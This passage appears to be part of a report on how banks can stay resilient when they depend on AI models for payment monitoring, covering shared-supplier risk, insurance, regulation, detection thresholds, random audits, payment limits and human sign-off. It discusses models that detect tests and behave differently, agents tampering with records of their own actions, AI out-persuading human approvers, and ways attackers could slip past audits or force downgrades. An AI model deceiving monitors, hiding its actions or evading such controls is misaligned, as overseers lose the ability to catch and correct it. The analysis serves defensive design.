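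Banks might avoid this problem by paying for priority. If banks account for 5% of each supplier's work and only the largest supplier's banks moved, the other suppliers' load would rise from 60 points to 62, or by about 3%. Those suppliers could make room by slowing down less urgent customers. That would work for banks, but hospitals and power companies might want the same priority, and a supplier could promise it to more customers than it can serve.

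*The AI Resilience Challenge* (Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St Gallen, November 2026) distinguishes two ways losses can spread, according to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026). *Concentration* means that many organisations depend on the same supplier, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. *Correlation* means that systems with nothing obvious in common still fail in similar ways because they use similar data, designs or decision rules.

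Correlation is harder to see because it may show up only as a pattern of similar claims, complaints and lawsuits at unrelated companies, rather than as a single event. According to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*, the study concludes that many firms get a false sense of security from using several AI suppliers.

The study is based on 50 interviews between July and September 2026, 36 with Zurich's own executives and 14 with outside specialists. The interviews are evidence of what experienced people worry about, but they don't measure how often different systems fail together. Zurich also has a commercial interest in how people see such risks. The study's conclusion about correlation is plausible mainly because it agrees with Kim and Goel's experiments.

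Teleborsa also says AI is finding software flaws faster, which pushes organisations to update the same systems at the same time. A faulty update, like CrowdStrike's in 2024, could then reach more organisations before anyone notices.

### Why insurers are wary of shared losses

A bank may hope to insure against losses it can't prevent. Suppose an insurer covers 100 banks, each with a 1% chance a year of losing £10m to a model failure. Its expected claims are £10m a year whether or not the banks fail together. If they fail independently, the chance of ten or more claims in one year is less than one in ten million. If they all use the same model and fail together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing £1bn. It must either hold enough capital to pay that or decline to cover the banks.

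*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that insurers openly offer cover for some AI losses, such as those from a model whose accuracy declines over time. For other losses, cover under older policies is unclear because those policies were written without AI in mind. Insurers explicitly exclude a third group. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, has written clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own exclusion.

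Leung and colleagues regard dependence on a few large models as the only really new problem for insurers, since one developer's error could produce claims from many customers at once. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one customer but could not readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Their evidence comes from insurers' public statements, and actual claims may turn out differently.

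Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises a similar view from Martin Eling, an insurance economist at St Gallen. He thinks insurers can manage operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, but that failures affecting many organisations at once are much harder to insure. So the bank may well be able to insure against failures its other controls already handle, but struggle to insure against one that also disables its backup.

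So far, insurers' claims data show little sign of trouble. Resilience (2026), an American cyber insurer, reports no losses from AI-specific attacks among its customers in the first half of the year. Supplier-related losses were only 2.3% of the total, down from 33.5% a year earlier. A swing that large suggests a few big events can dominate supplier losses, so one quiet half-year is a poor guide to the next. The period also ended just before the attack on Hugging Face.

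### What regulators can see that banks cannot

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described both of Zurich's mechanisms in *Financial Stability in Focus* in April 2025. It warned that reliance on a small number of AI providers could threaten the whole financial system if one suffered a serious disruption, especially if firms could not move quickly to another. It also warned that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge risks in the same way.

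No single bank is well placed to find these connections. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study that Microsoft helped to fund, explains why a regulated firm may not know about risks that arise earlier in the supply chain. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not realise that they have created a risk. The risk may also come from the way several companies' technologies interact, and so appear only once the firm uses the system. Reed and colleagues conclude that regulators need to extend regulation to the supply chain itself.

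The critical third parties regime does this for suppliers that the Treasury designates, which it can do if a failure in their services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Under rules that took effect in January 2025, a designated supplier must map what its important services depend on, test whether it could keep them going in severe scenarios, and report serious incidents to regulators and to the firms it serves. This could give regulators the information that customers lacked in September, when nobody outside the companies could tell whether Claude and Grok had failed for the same reason.

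The regime addresses concentration better than correlation. Oversight of a cloud company covers the data centres where a model runs, but it doesn't automatically cover the company that trained the model, which the Treasury would have to designate separately. Even then, the tests mainly assess whether a service keeps running, so two developers could both pass while their models kept missing the same suspicious payments.

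To find weaknesses that many firms' models share, someone would have to give the models the same cases and compare their mistakes. A regulator could do this with a set of old payments whose outcomes are known. It could also have every large bank practise losing the same AI supplier on the same day, to test what happens when they all switch to their backups at once. The Bank of England already runs sector-wide disruption exercises, so it would mostly need to choose a new scenario.

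## Whether monitoring would trigger the switch to reduced operation

A backup protects the bank only if somebody switches to it in time, so graceful degradation needs a rule for when to switch as well as a reduced service. Deciding when to switch is easy during an outage, but harder when the model still answers every alert on time and gets more of them wrong.

### Four levels of service

The bank in the running example could plan four levels. Every morning it runs both the model and its fixed rules on 200 past payments that it knows were suspicious, and counts how many each wrongly clears. Suppose the model normally misses two (1%) and the rules miss 22 (11%). These figures and the thresholds in the table are assumptions.

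| Level | What happens to the day's 20,000 alerts | When the bank uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model alone | The model clears about 19,000 without review, and analysts decide the other 1,000 | The model misses fewer than 6 of the 200 |
| 2. Sign-off on high-value alerts | Analysts decide all 2,500 high-value alerts, and the model sorts the rest | The model misses 6 to 22 |
| 3. Fixed rules | Analysts decide the high-value alerts, and the rules sort the rest | The model misses more than 22, or gives no answers for 30 minutes |
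| 4. Staff only | Analysts decide the high-value alerts and 500 others, and 17,000 go unchecked | The rules miss 40 or more, or the payment records are wrong |

The bank shouldn't switch to the rules as soon as the model gets worse. A model that misses 15 of the 200 is far below its usual standard but still better than the rules, so switching it off would let more suspicious payments through. Level 2 limits the damage in the meantime, but even a full team of analysts then has time for only 500 lower-value alerts.

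This reasoning assumes that the model's errors are accidental. If the bank suspects that someone is steering the model, the model's score on old payments is a poor guide to what it will do next, and the bank should go straight to level 3.

Level 4 depends on having enough trained staff, and the bank must also decide what to do with the 17,000 payments that nobody has checked. It can release them (*failing open*), which lets money launderers move funds unchecked for a day, or hold them (*failing closed*), which leaves thousands of customers waiting for wages and rent. The bank should probably decide this in advance, and it might reasonably choose differently for a regular salary payment and a transfer to a new account abroad.

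It also needs a rule for stepping back up, which could be to return to level 1 only after the model has missed fewer than six payments on each of three consecutive mornings. A model that was still missing 5% of payments would meet this condition about one time in 4,000.

### Why uptime figures miss a silent failure

During Claude's major outage on 2 June 2026, customers' software received error codes and Anthropic's status page reported the problem, according to Thoughtworks' *Claude outage, June 2026* (2026). A bank could easily make such errors trigger level 3 automatically, but a silent failure produces no such signal.

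Shelby likens this to *grey failure*, the engineers' term for a component that is neither fully working nor fully failed. He thinks AI turns grey failure from an exception into the normal case. He proposes setting impact tolerances for correctness as well as availability. A model that checked every high-value alert by the end of the day, but badly, would meet the bank's current tolerance. The bank could also require the model to catch more than 97% of known suspicious payments, which means missing fewer than six in 200.

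Shelby concedes that such monitoring is considerably harder when a firm reaches the model through a supplier's interface, because the supplier can change the version without notice. Anthropic's experience suggests that the supplier may not notice a decline either.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse, without stopping them, between August and early September 2025. One bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August, and after a routine change on 29 August it affected 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Users complained, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

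The bank's morning check would probably have missed the problem too. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, fewer than two of its 200 test payments would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if the model had got all of those wrong, the expected number of errors would have risen only from 2 to about 3.6, which would usually have left the bank at level 1. In the worst hour, about 32 test payments would have been misrouted, but a daily check could easily have missed that hour.

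Anthropic responded by promising to run quality checks continuously on its live systems. In spring 2026 users complained again, this time about Claude Code, its programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes Anthropic made in March and April. At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's own use of the tool reproduced the problems. One change contained a bug that made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning, which human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of test had all missed. The changes did not affect the API, the direct connection to the model that a bank would be more likely to use.

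*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures, lasting from 13 hours to 60 days, in a personal-assistant system that Wu built and runs. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other automated checks, but a person reading the output caught about 70% of the failures. In one case, a fault fed an error page to the model, which turned it into a confident report about a nonexistent crisis at a technology company. A bank's analysts could be similarly misled if a model lost access to customer records but still explained its clearances fluently.

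Wu's figures understate how well automated checks work, because Wu included only failures that those checks had missed for a time. The figures also come from one system, and Wu classified the failures with help from an AI model and without independent reviewers. Still, they suggest that the bank should have someone regularly read the model's output, even when every indicator looks normal.

### What a check of 200 known cases can detect

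Suppose the model's accuracy on suspicious payments falls from 99% to 95%. It then misses 25 of the day's 500 suspicious payments instead of 5. The morning check would show about 10 errors where the bank expected 2. A model that was still 99% accurate would make 10 or more errors in this check by chance only about once in 25,000 days, so a count of 10 is strong evidence of a real decline.

The count will vary from day to day, however, and the bank has to choose a threshold that balances false alarms against delay:

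| Errors in 200 that trigger a step down | False alarms from a model at 99% | Chance of a same-day trigger at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 day in 62 | 94% |
| 8 | About 1 day in 1,000 | 79% |
| 10 | About 1 day in 25,000 | 55% |

A threshold of six is suitable for the move to level 2, because a false alarm every two months means no more than a busy day for the bank. The bank would want stronger evidence before taking a step that would delay thousands of payments.

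Smaller declines take longer to detect. If accuracy falls to 98%, the model misses twice as many suspicious payments as before, but the check reaches six errors on only about one day in five. A running total would help, because over ten days the bank would see about 40 errors instead of 20, a difference that would rarely occur by chance.

The 200 payments all have to be suspicious, because a random 200 of the day's alerts would include only about five suspicious ones, too few for a useful measurement. But the bank can test the model only on already discovered crimes, so a good score is weak evidence that the model would catch new ones.

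The model may also behave differently during a check than in its normal work. Some models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international scientific assessment.

More realistic tests reduce this problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, without identifying details, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. The models suspected they were being tested about as rarely as they did with real users, and far less often than in ordinary evaluations. The bank could similarly run last month's alerts through a new version of its model before accepting it.

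That would still not guarantee good behaviour in use. In Williams and colleagues' worst prediction, one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common after release as they had estimated from the simulation. They blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulation and real conditions, and they think engineers can reduce those differences.

### What a random audit can detect

The bank can avoid the recognition problem by auditing a random sample of live alerts after the model has handled them, because the model cannot predict which ones will be audited.

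Suppose a criminal gang has gained influence over the model, which now wrongly clears 10 chosen alerts a day. Analysts re-examine a random 200 of the day's 20,000 alerts, so each alert has a 1% chance of selection:

**chance of including at least one of the ten = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%**

The analysts would have to audit about 5,200 alerts to have a 95% chance of triggering the switch within the day. A full team can handle only 3,000 alerts a day and already has 1,000 to decide. Even if it spent all its remaining time on audits, the chance would be about 65%.

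Auditing for longer helps more than adding staff. With four analysts doing 200 audits a day, the chance of including at least one of the gang's payments also reaches 95% after 30 days, by which time the model has wrongly cleared 300 of them. The chance passes 50% after about a week, when the gang has moved 70 payments.

Audits are therefore much better at catching sustained wrongdoing than a single act. A gang that needs ten payments on one day has a 90% chance of avoiding an audit, and a gang that needs only one has a 99% chance.

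These figures also assume that auditors recognise every bad payment they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance of detection after 30 days drops from 95% to 78%, and the bank needs 60 days to reach 95%. If the paperwork is good enough to fool every auditor, audits won't detect the bad payments however many are done.

One bad payment doesn't prove anything deliberate is going on, either. The model already misses five suspicious payments a day by accident, so a month of audits would include one or two anyway. The gang's payments would raise the expected number to four or five. The auditors would have to look at what the mistakes have in common, such as a shared recipient.

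The bank can improve the odds by concentrating its audits on the alerts where a mistake would cost most. If it drew all 200 audits from the 2,500 high-value alerts, and those included the gang's ten payments, the chance of auditing at least one of them on the first day would rise to about 57%. But a gang that learned this would switch to smaller payments, so the bank should still draw some audits at random from all alerts.

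### When an attacker wants the bank to step down

Stepping down is usually the cautious choice, but an attacker may want the bank to do it because the reduced service stops less fraud. A gang that sent 100 small payments, all of which raised alerts, would expect about one to get through with the model working normally and about 11 under the level 3 rules.

Network security has a well-known precedent, the *downgrade attack*. For years, many browsers that failed to connect to a website using a recent version of the web's encryption protocol would try again with an older one, so that old websites kept working. In 2014, Bodo Möller, Thai Duong and Krzysztof Kotowicz of Google showed in *This POODLE Bites* that an attacker who could interfere with the connection could cause those failures on purpose, then exploit a weakness in a version that was almost 18 years old. Engineers responded by letting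 servers refuse unnecessary downgrades, and browser makers soon dropped the old version.

Outsiders can trip some of the bank's thresholds more easily than others. A gang cannot change the 200 known payments in the morning check, but it might overload the service until the model stops answering, or distort the results of live audits, which depend on the payments that people send. However, a model can recognise the morning check more easily than a live audit. The bank therefore has good reason to run both, and to have a person look for signs of interference before the bank moves to a weaker level.

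The browser makers dropped the weak fallback, but this is harder for a bank, which has to process payments somehow. It could hold more payments at level 3, so that a gang would gain little from provoking the move. But then anyone who wanted to disrupt the bank, such as an extortionist, could provoke the move to hold up thousands of payments. The bank has to decide which risk is greater.

### Limits and stops outside the model

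A supporter of the supplier argument can reply that the bank doesn't need to detect every failure if it limits how much an undetected failure can cost. Limits on payment size are especially useful because they also make audits more effective.

The bank could set a maximum size for payments that the model can release without an analyst. If the maximum is £50,000, a gang needs 200 payments to steal £10m, and there is a 13% chance that a 1% audit includes none of them. If the maximum is £5,000, the gang needs 2,000 payments, and the chance of avoiding the audit falls to about one in 500 million. Even if auditors recognise only half the bad payments they see, the gang's chance of escaping notice is about one in 23,000. However, the lower maximum sends more payments to the analysts.

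Size limits also help against a single act, where audits are weakest. Ten payments of up to £5,000 each can cost the bank at most £50,000, whether or not anyone notices.

An audit is also of little use if it discovers a fraud only after all the money has gone. If the model can release no more than £500,000 a day to new recipients, a gang using new accounts would need at least 20 days to steal £10m. That would give the auditors a good chance of finding the scheme while most of the money was still in the bank.

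None of this works if the bank relies on the model's account of what it has released. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents may try to tamper with records of their own actions. The payment system should therefore keep its own count of the money released and stop at the limit, whatever the model reports. Shelby also recommends giving AI components login credentials that cover only their task and expire quickly. The bank could then shut the model out without its cooperation by refusing to renew them.

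The stops can also fail without anyone noticing. Wu discovered that 67 automated checks had been running for months without testing anything, and now breaks the system on purpose to confirm that each alarm goes off. The bank could run a similar test by adding ten wrong answers to the results of a morning check, without telling the staff on duty, and seeing whether the bank moves to level 2.

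## Whether human sign-off is an independent check

Banks have long relied on separation of duties, a rule under which one employee prepares a transaction and another approves it. This prevents a clerk from stealing alone and gives typing errors a second look. Barings, a British merchant bank, did not apply the rule in Singapore, where its trader Nick Leeson also ran the office that settled and recorded his trades. This let him hide losses that reached £827m and bankrupted the bank in February 1995.

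The rule fails when the two employees collude. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which compiles fraud cases from around the world, regularly finds that the median loss is about four times as large when three or more people take part as when one person acts alone. Collusion may not explain the whole difference, since a large fraud may need more people.

A thief who recruits a colleague risks being refused and reported. An embedded model trying to get a bad payment approved wouldn't need to recruit anybody. If the approver knows only what the model reports about the payment, an honest approver may approve it just as an accomplice would.

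### Where the approver's information comes from

Suppose an analyst at the bank in the running example has to sign off one of the model's clearances. The analyst could open the payment record, look up the recipient and compare the payment with the customer's earlier ones. Or the analyst could read only the model's summary, which describes a regular supplier and a normal amount, and click "approve". An analyst who does this may notice if the summary contradicts itself, but cannot tell that it omits last week's change to the supplier's account number. For omissions like that, β, the share of one check's failures that also disable the other, is close to 1.

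Another copy of the same model would probably share its blind spots, and the analyst may not know that two tools run on the same model.

Asking the model to explain itself may not help either. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review article on medical education, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and seeing the AI's reasons does not consistently correct this. Sometimes the reasons make people trust a wrong recommendation more. A link to the original payment record would probably help the analyst more than a longer summary.

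### Eighty-six seconds an alert

The bank might decide to have people sign off on every alert. With 20,000 alerts in an eight-hour day, its 60 analysts would have 86 seconds for each, compared with 9.6 minutes when they handle their usual 50 alerts each. If a proper check takes 9.6 minutes, the team can properly check at most 3,000 alerts, or 15%, and must sign off on the rest without a proper check. The bank would do at least as well by choosing which 3,000 to check and acknowledging that nobody had checked the others.

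The analysts would also have few errors to find. On the earlier assumptions, the model wrongly clears five suspicious payments a day among its 19,000 clearances. Each analyst would approve about 317 clearances a day and see a wrong one roughly once every 12 working days. An analyst who approved them all unread would be right 99.97% of the time.

People are bad at spotting things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The model's wrong clearances would be nearly 40 times rarer than one in a hundred.

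### Professionals who received wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it enough. Most of the recent trials come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as the usual medical sources. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

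Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their preferred diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The errors presumably lowered scores more on the three flawed cases than these averages show, because the averages include the three sound cases. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

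An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a larger effect. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that further training was markedly protective, although the sample was small. A bank that assigned sign-off to new recruits to save money would therefore be relying on the people most likely to follow a wrong answer.

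The results of these experiments don't apply directly to a bank, because the advice was wrong far more often than the bank's model is and no patient depended on the answer. People may also trust a model that is almost always right more than one that is wrong in every third or fourth case, which would make its rare mistakes harder to catch.

By contrast, Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject found that people distrust algorithms and override them, even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. The tendency is strongest among experts. But general distrust doesn't make someone a good approver. Analysts who rejected one clearance in five at random would delay thousands of legitimate payments and still miss four-fifths of the bad ones. The bank needs analysts who reject clearances more often when the model is wrong than when it is right.

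### How often people approve an agent's requests

In everyday use, users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Approving so many might be sensible, since most commands are harmless.

To find out, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replace the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 86 seconds per alert, the bank's analysts would reach their fiftieth alert after about 72 minutes.

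An automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught six of those. If the people and the filter had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16. People therefore seem to have tended to miss the same commands as the filter, though the numbers are small. Requiring both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89% to only 89.6%.

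These figures come from the developer, Anthropic, which published them when it announced that the filter would replace the requests by default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

If the bank's analysts did no better, they would catch fewer than one of the model's five daily mistakes, and the work would take the whole team all day. If the errors of the fixed rules described earlier were independent of the model's, the rules would flag four or five of those mistakes and give the analysts only 1,900 extra alerts to review.

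### A company whose output doubled

Software companies normally have a colleague review each proposed change, or *pull request*, before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI affects this kind of sign-off, following 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI. Ten months later, there were 2.09 times as many pull requests per active developer as in early 2025.

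The number of reviewers grew more slowly than the work, and the load on each one doubled.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

About half of all pull requests received a silent approval (one without a written comment) both before and after. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, there were many more silent approvals.

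The share of changes that undid earlier ones, called reverts, fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-written change than to add a feature. These results, which a supporter of the supplier argument could cite, are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but much weaker evidence that the lost reviews had been useless. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. A company reverts a change only when somebody has noticed a fault in it, and fewer people were looking. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people no longer caught, or those faults may still be in the code.

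Reviewers do not seem to have been especially lax with AI-written work. Compared with other changes by the same developer in the same month, AI-written ones were as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. The reviewers' problem was probably the total amount of work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removes the gap.

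### When the model argues for approval

An analyst who doubts a clearance might ask the model to defend it, and models can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a political position, AI moved people 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, all of them at least semi-finalists in major international competitions. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7p.

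The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted how much people changed their views. Accuracy mattered much less, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters given extra coaching.

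An analyst with 86 seconds would have about two seconds for each of 37 claims. The bank could limit the model to a short explanation in a fixed format, with each claim linked to a record. This would probably remove the advantage the model gets from making many claims, though the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion.

The experiments concerned political opinions and donations, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade. A bank's model has no such instruction, and an analyst can check a payment more directly than people can check a political opinion. The experiments are therefore mainly relevant to an adversarial failure, in which the model, on its own or because someone is steering it, tries to get the payment approved. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they asked again five to ten months later. Such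 fading would do little to protect a bank, because the payment leaves as soon as the analyst approves it.

### When sign-off works

Sign-off still has some value. The maintainer who rejected an agent's malicious code in July stopped an attack that the testers' own safeguards had let through.

Even a careless check can expose a scheme that involves many payments. If a gang sent ten bad payments a day and the analysts had a 13.6% chance of catching each one, independently, they would have a 77% chance of catching at least one on the first day. A random audit of 200 alerts would have a 9.6% chance of doing so, but would need four analysts instead of 60. The analysts would do worse against a gang with convincing paperwork, since the testers' 13.6% was for commands that looked dangerous.

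Banks have also stopped large thefts this way. In February 2016 thieves posing as Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 transfer requests, worth $951m, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept an account. The thieves could both create and approve the messages, so the central bank's separation of duties gave no protection. The New York Fed blocked 30 of the requests, worth about $850m. Deutsche Bank queried a $20m transfer it was passing on to Sri Lanka because the thieves had misspelled "foundation", and that money was recovered. The other four went through, and $81m reached accounts in the Philippines.

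The staff who stopped the payments worked for other institutions, so the thieves did not control what those staff saw. The staff also had the authority to hold a payment and ask questions. They were also lucky, because the thieves might have collected another $20m if they had not made a spelling mistake.

Evidence from outside the model seems to help in controlled conditions too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged across three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. Because they received both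 aids together, the trial can't show which one helped. Planted errors are also probably easier for other models to spot than natural ones, since different models often make the same natural errors, as Kim and colleagues found.

Approvers can also keep their judgement separate by recording it before they see the model's answer. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student prize essay based on a simulated firm of 200 people, estimates that spreading the work across several AI vendors would cut the worst losses by about 15%, and that recording judgements first would cut them by more. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, and the rule can backfire if staff judge less well than the AI. It also takes the full 9.6 minutes per alert, so the bank could use it for only a small share of its payments.

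People appear to look harder when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to run a command, but 39% of the plans it proposes. Some may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but they are at least reading it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The bank could similarly reserve sign-off for decisions such as large payments to new recipients, and not count an analyst's refusals against a daily target of 50 alerts.

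The bank could also measure how well sign-off works. Airports insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans, which keeps the screening staff alert and records how many they miss. Similarly, the bank could add 100 known suspicious payments to the approval queue over a month, marked as cleared by the model, and count how many the analysts refuse. If they refused only 14, the bank would know that sign-off was adding very little.

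### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls "automation bias". Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

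Article 14 comes close to the old banking rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 14 probably won't cover the bank's payment monitoring, even if the bank operates in the EU.

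A bank could still adopt it as a standard, but its weakest part is probably the duty to keep people aware of automation bias. The doctors in Pakistan had been taught to evaluate AI output critically, and the planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points. The authority to overrule the model is more useful, provided the analyst has more than 86 seconds to use it.

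## Whether an organisation can run without the model or leave it

The bank in the running example will eventually have to do without its model, either for a few hours during an outage or permanently when it changes supplier. During an outage, it needs enough people who can still do the work by hand. Changing supplier requires a replacement and time to move, and the bank may also have to repair things the old model changed.

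### Analysts who can still do the work

The bank's 60 analysts can cover the high-value alerts by hand, but a team cut to 20 could not, and the bank could not hire replacements in time. If recruiting and training an analyst takes three months (an assumed figure), a bank that lost its model in June would not have a full team again until September.

Even a full team would face different work in an outage. About half of the 1,000 alerts the model passes on are genuinely suspicious, but without the model the analysts would work through unsorted alerts, of which only about one in 40 is. Wolfe and colleagues found that people tend to miss what they rarely see, so the analysts might miss more than usual even if they had forgotten nothing.

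Staff turnover adds to the problem. Suppose a fifth of the analysts leave each year, and their replacements have only ever worked with the model. A year after the bank introduces the model, 48 of the 60 analysts will have experience of unsorted alerts, which is fewer than the 50 the bank needs, and after five years about 20 will.

The bank can use the random audit described earlier to give its staff practice with little extra work. The audit takes four analysts a day to re-examine 200 alerts. If the auditors do not see the model's answers and the whole team takes turns, each analyst will get a day of unsorted alerts every three weeks. That would partly meet Shelby's condition that staff count as a fallback only if they practise often enough. A team of 20 would have no time for this practice, because the normal alerts would fill the day.

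Some staff may also turn to other AI tools without telling anyone. Infosecurity Magazine warns that employees who lose access to an approved AI tool find workarounds, often with unapproved tools. An analyst with 50 payments to check might paste them into a personal chatbot. The bank would then have a breach of confidentiality as well as an outage. If this happened in a drill, the bank would overestimate what its team could do without AI.

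### Doctors who used AI and then worked without it

Some of the most direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI, either before or after their clinics introduced the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports a margin of uncertainty of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

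Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that this study was observational, so another change at the same time could explain the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* also concludes that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

A Norwegian study found no lasting loss of skill from using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted how often each doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

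| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. After they stopped using it, their results were almost the same as before they started, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors got worse between the first and last phases, five got better and two stayed about the same.

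The study was too small to rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of uncertainty includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

The two studies could both be right, because Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. If so, analysts at a bank that leaves its supplier permanently would recover their skill. That would help less in an outage, when the analysts have to switch to unaided work immediately and finish the high-value alerts by the end of the day.

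Looking for growths on a screen differs from judging payments, so the bank should measure its own staff. It could test them on a set of old alerts with known outcomes before it introduces the model, then on a similar set every year, to see whether their unaided results decline.

### What EU law requires of an exit plan

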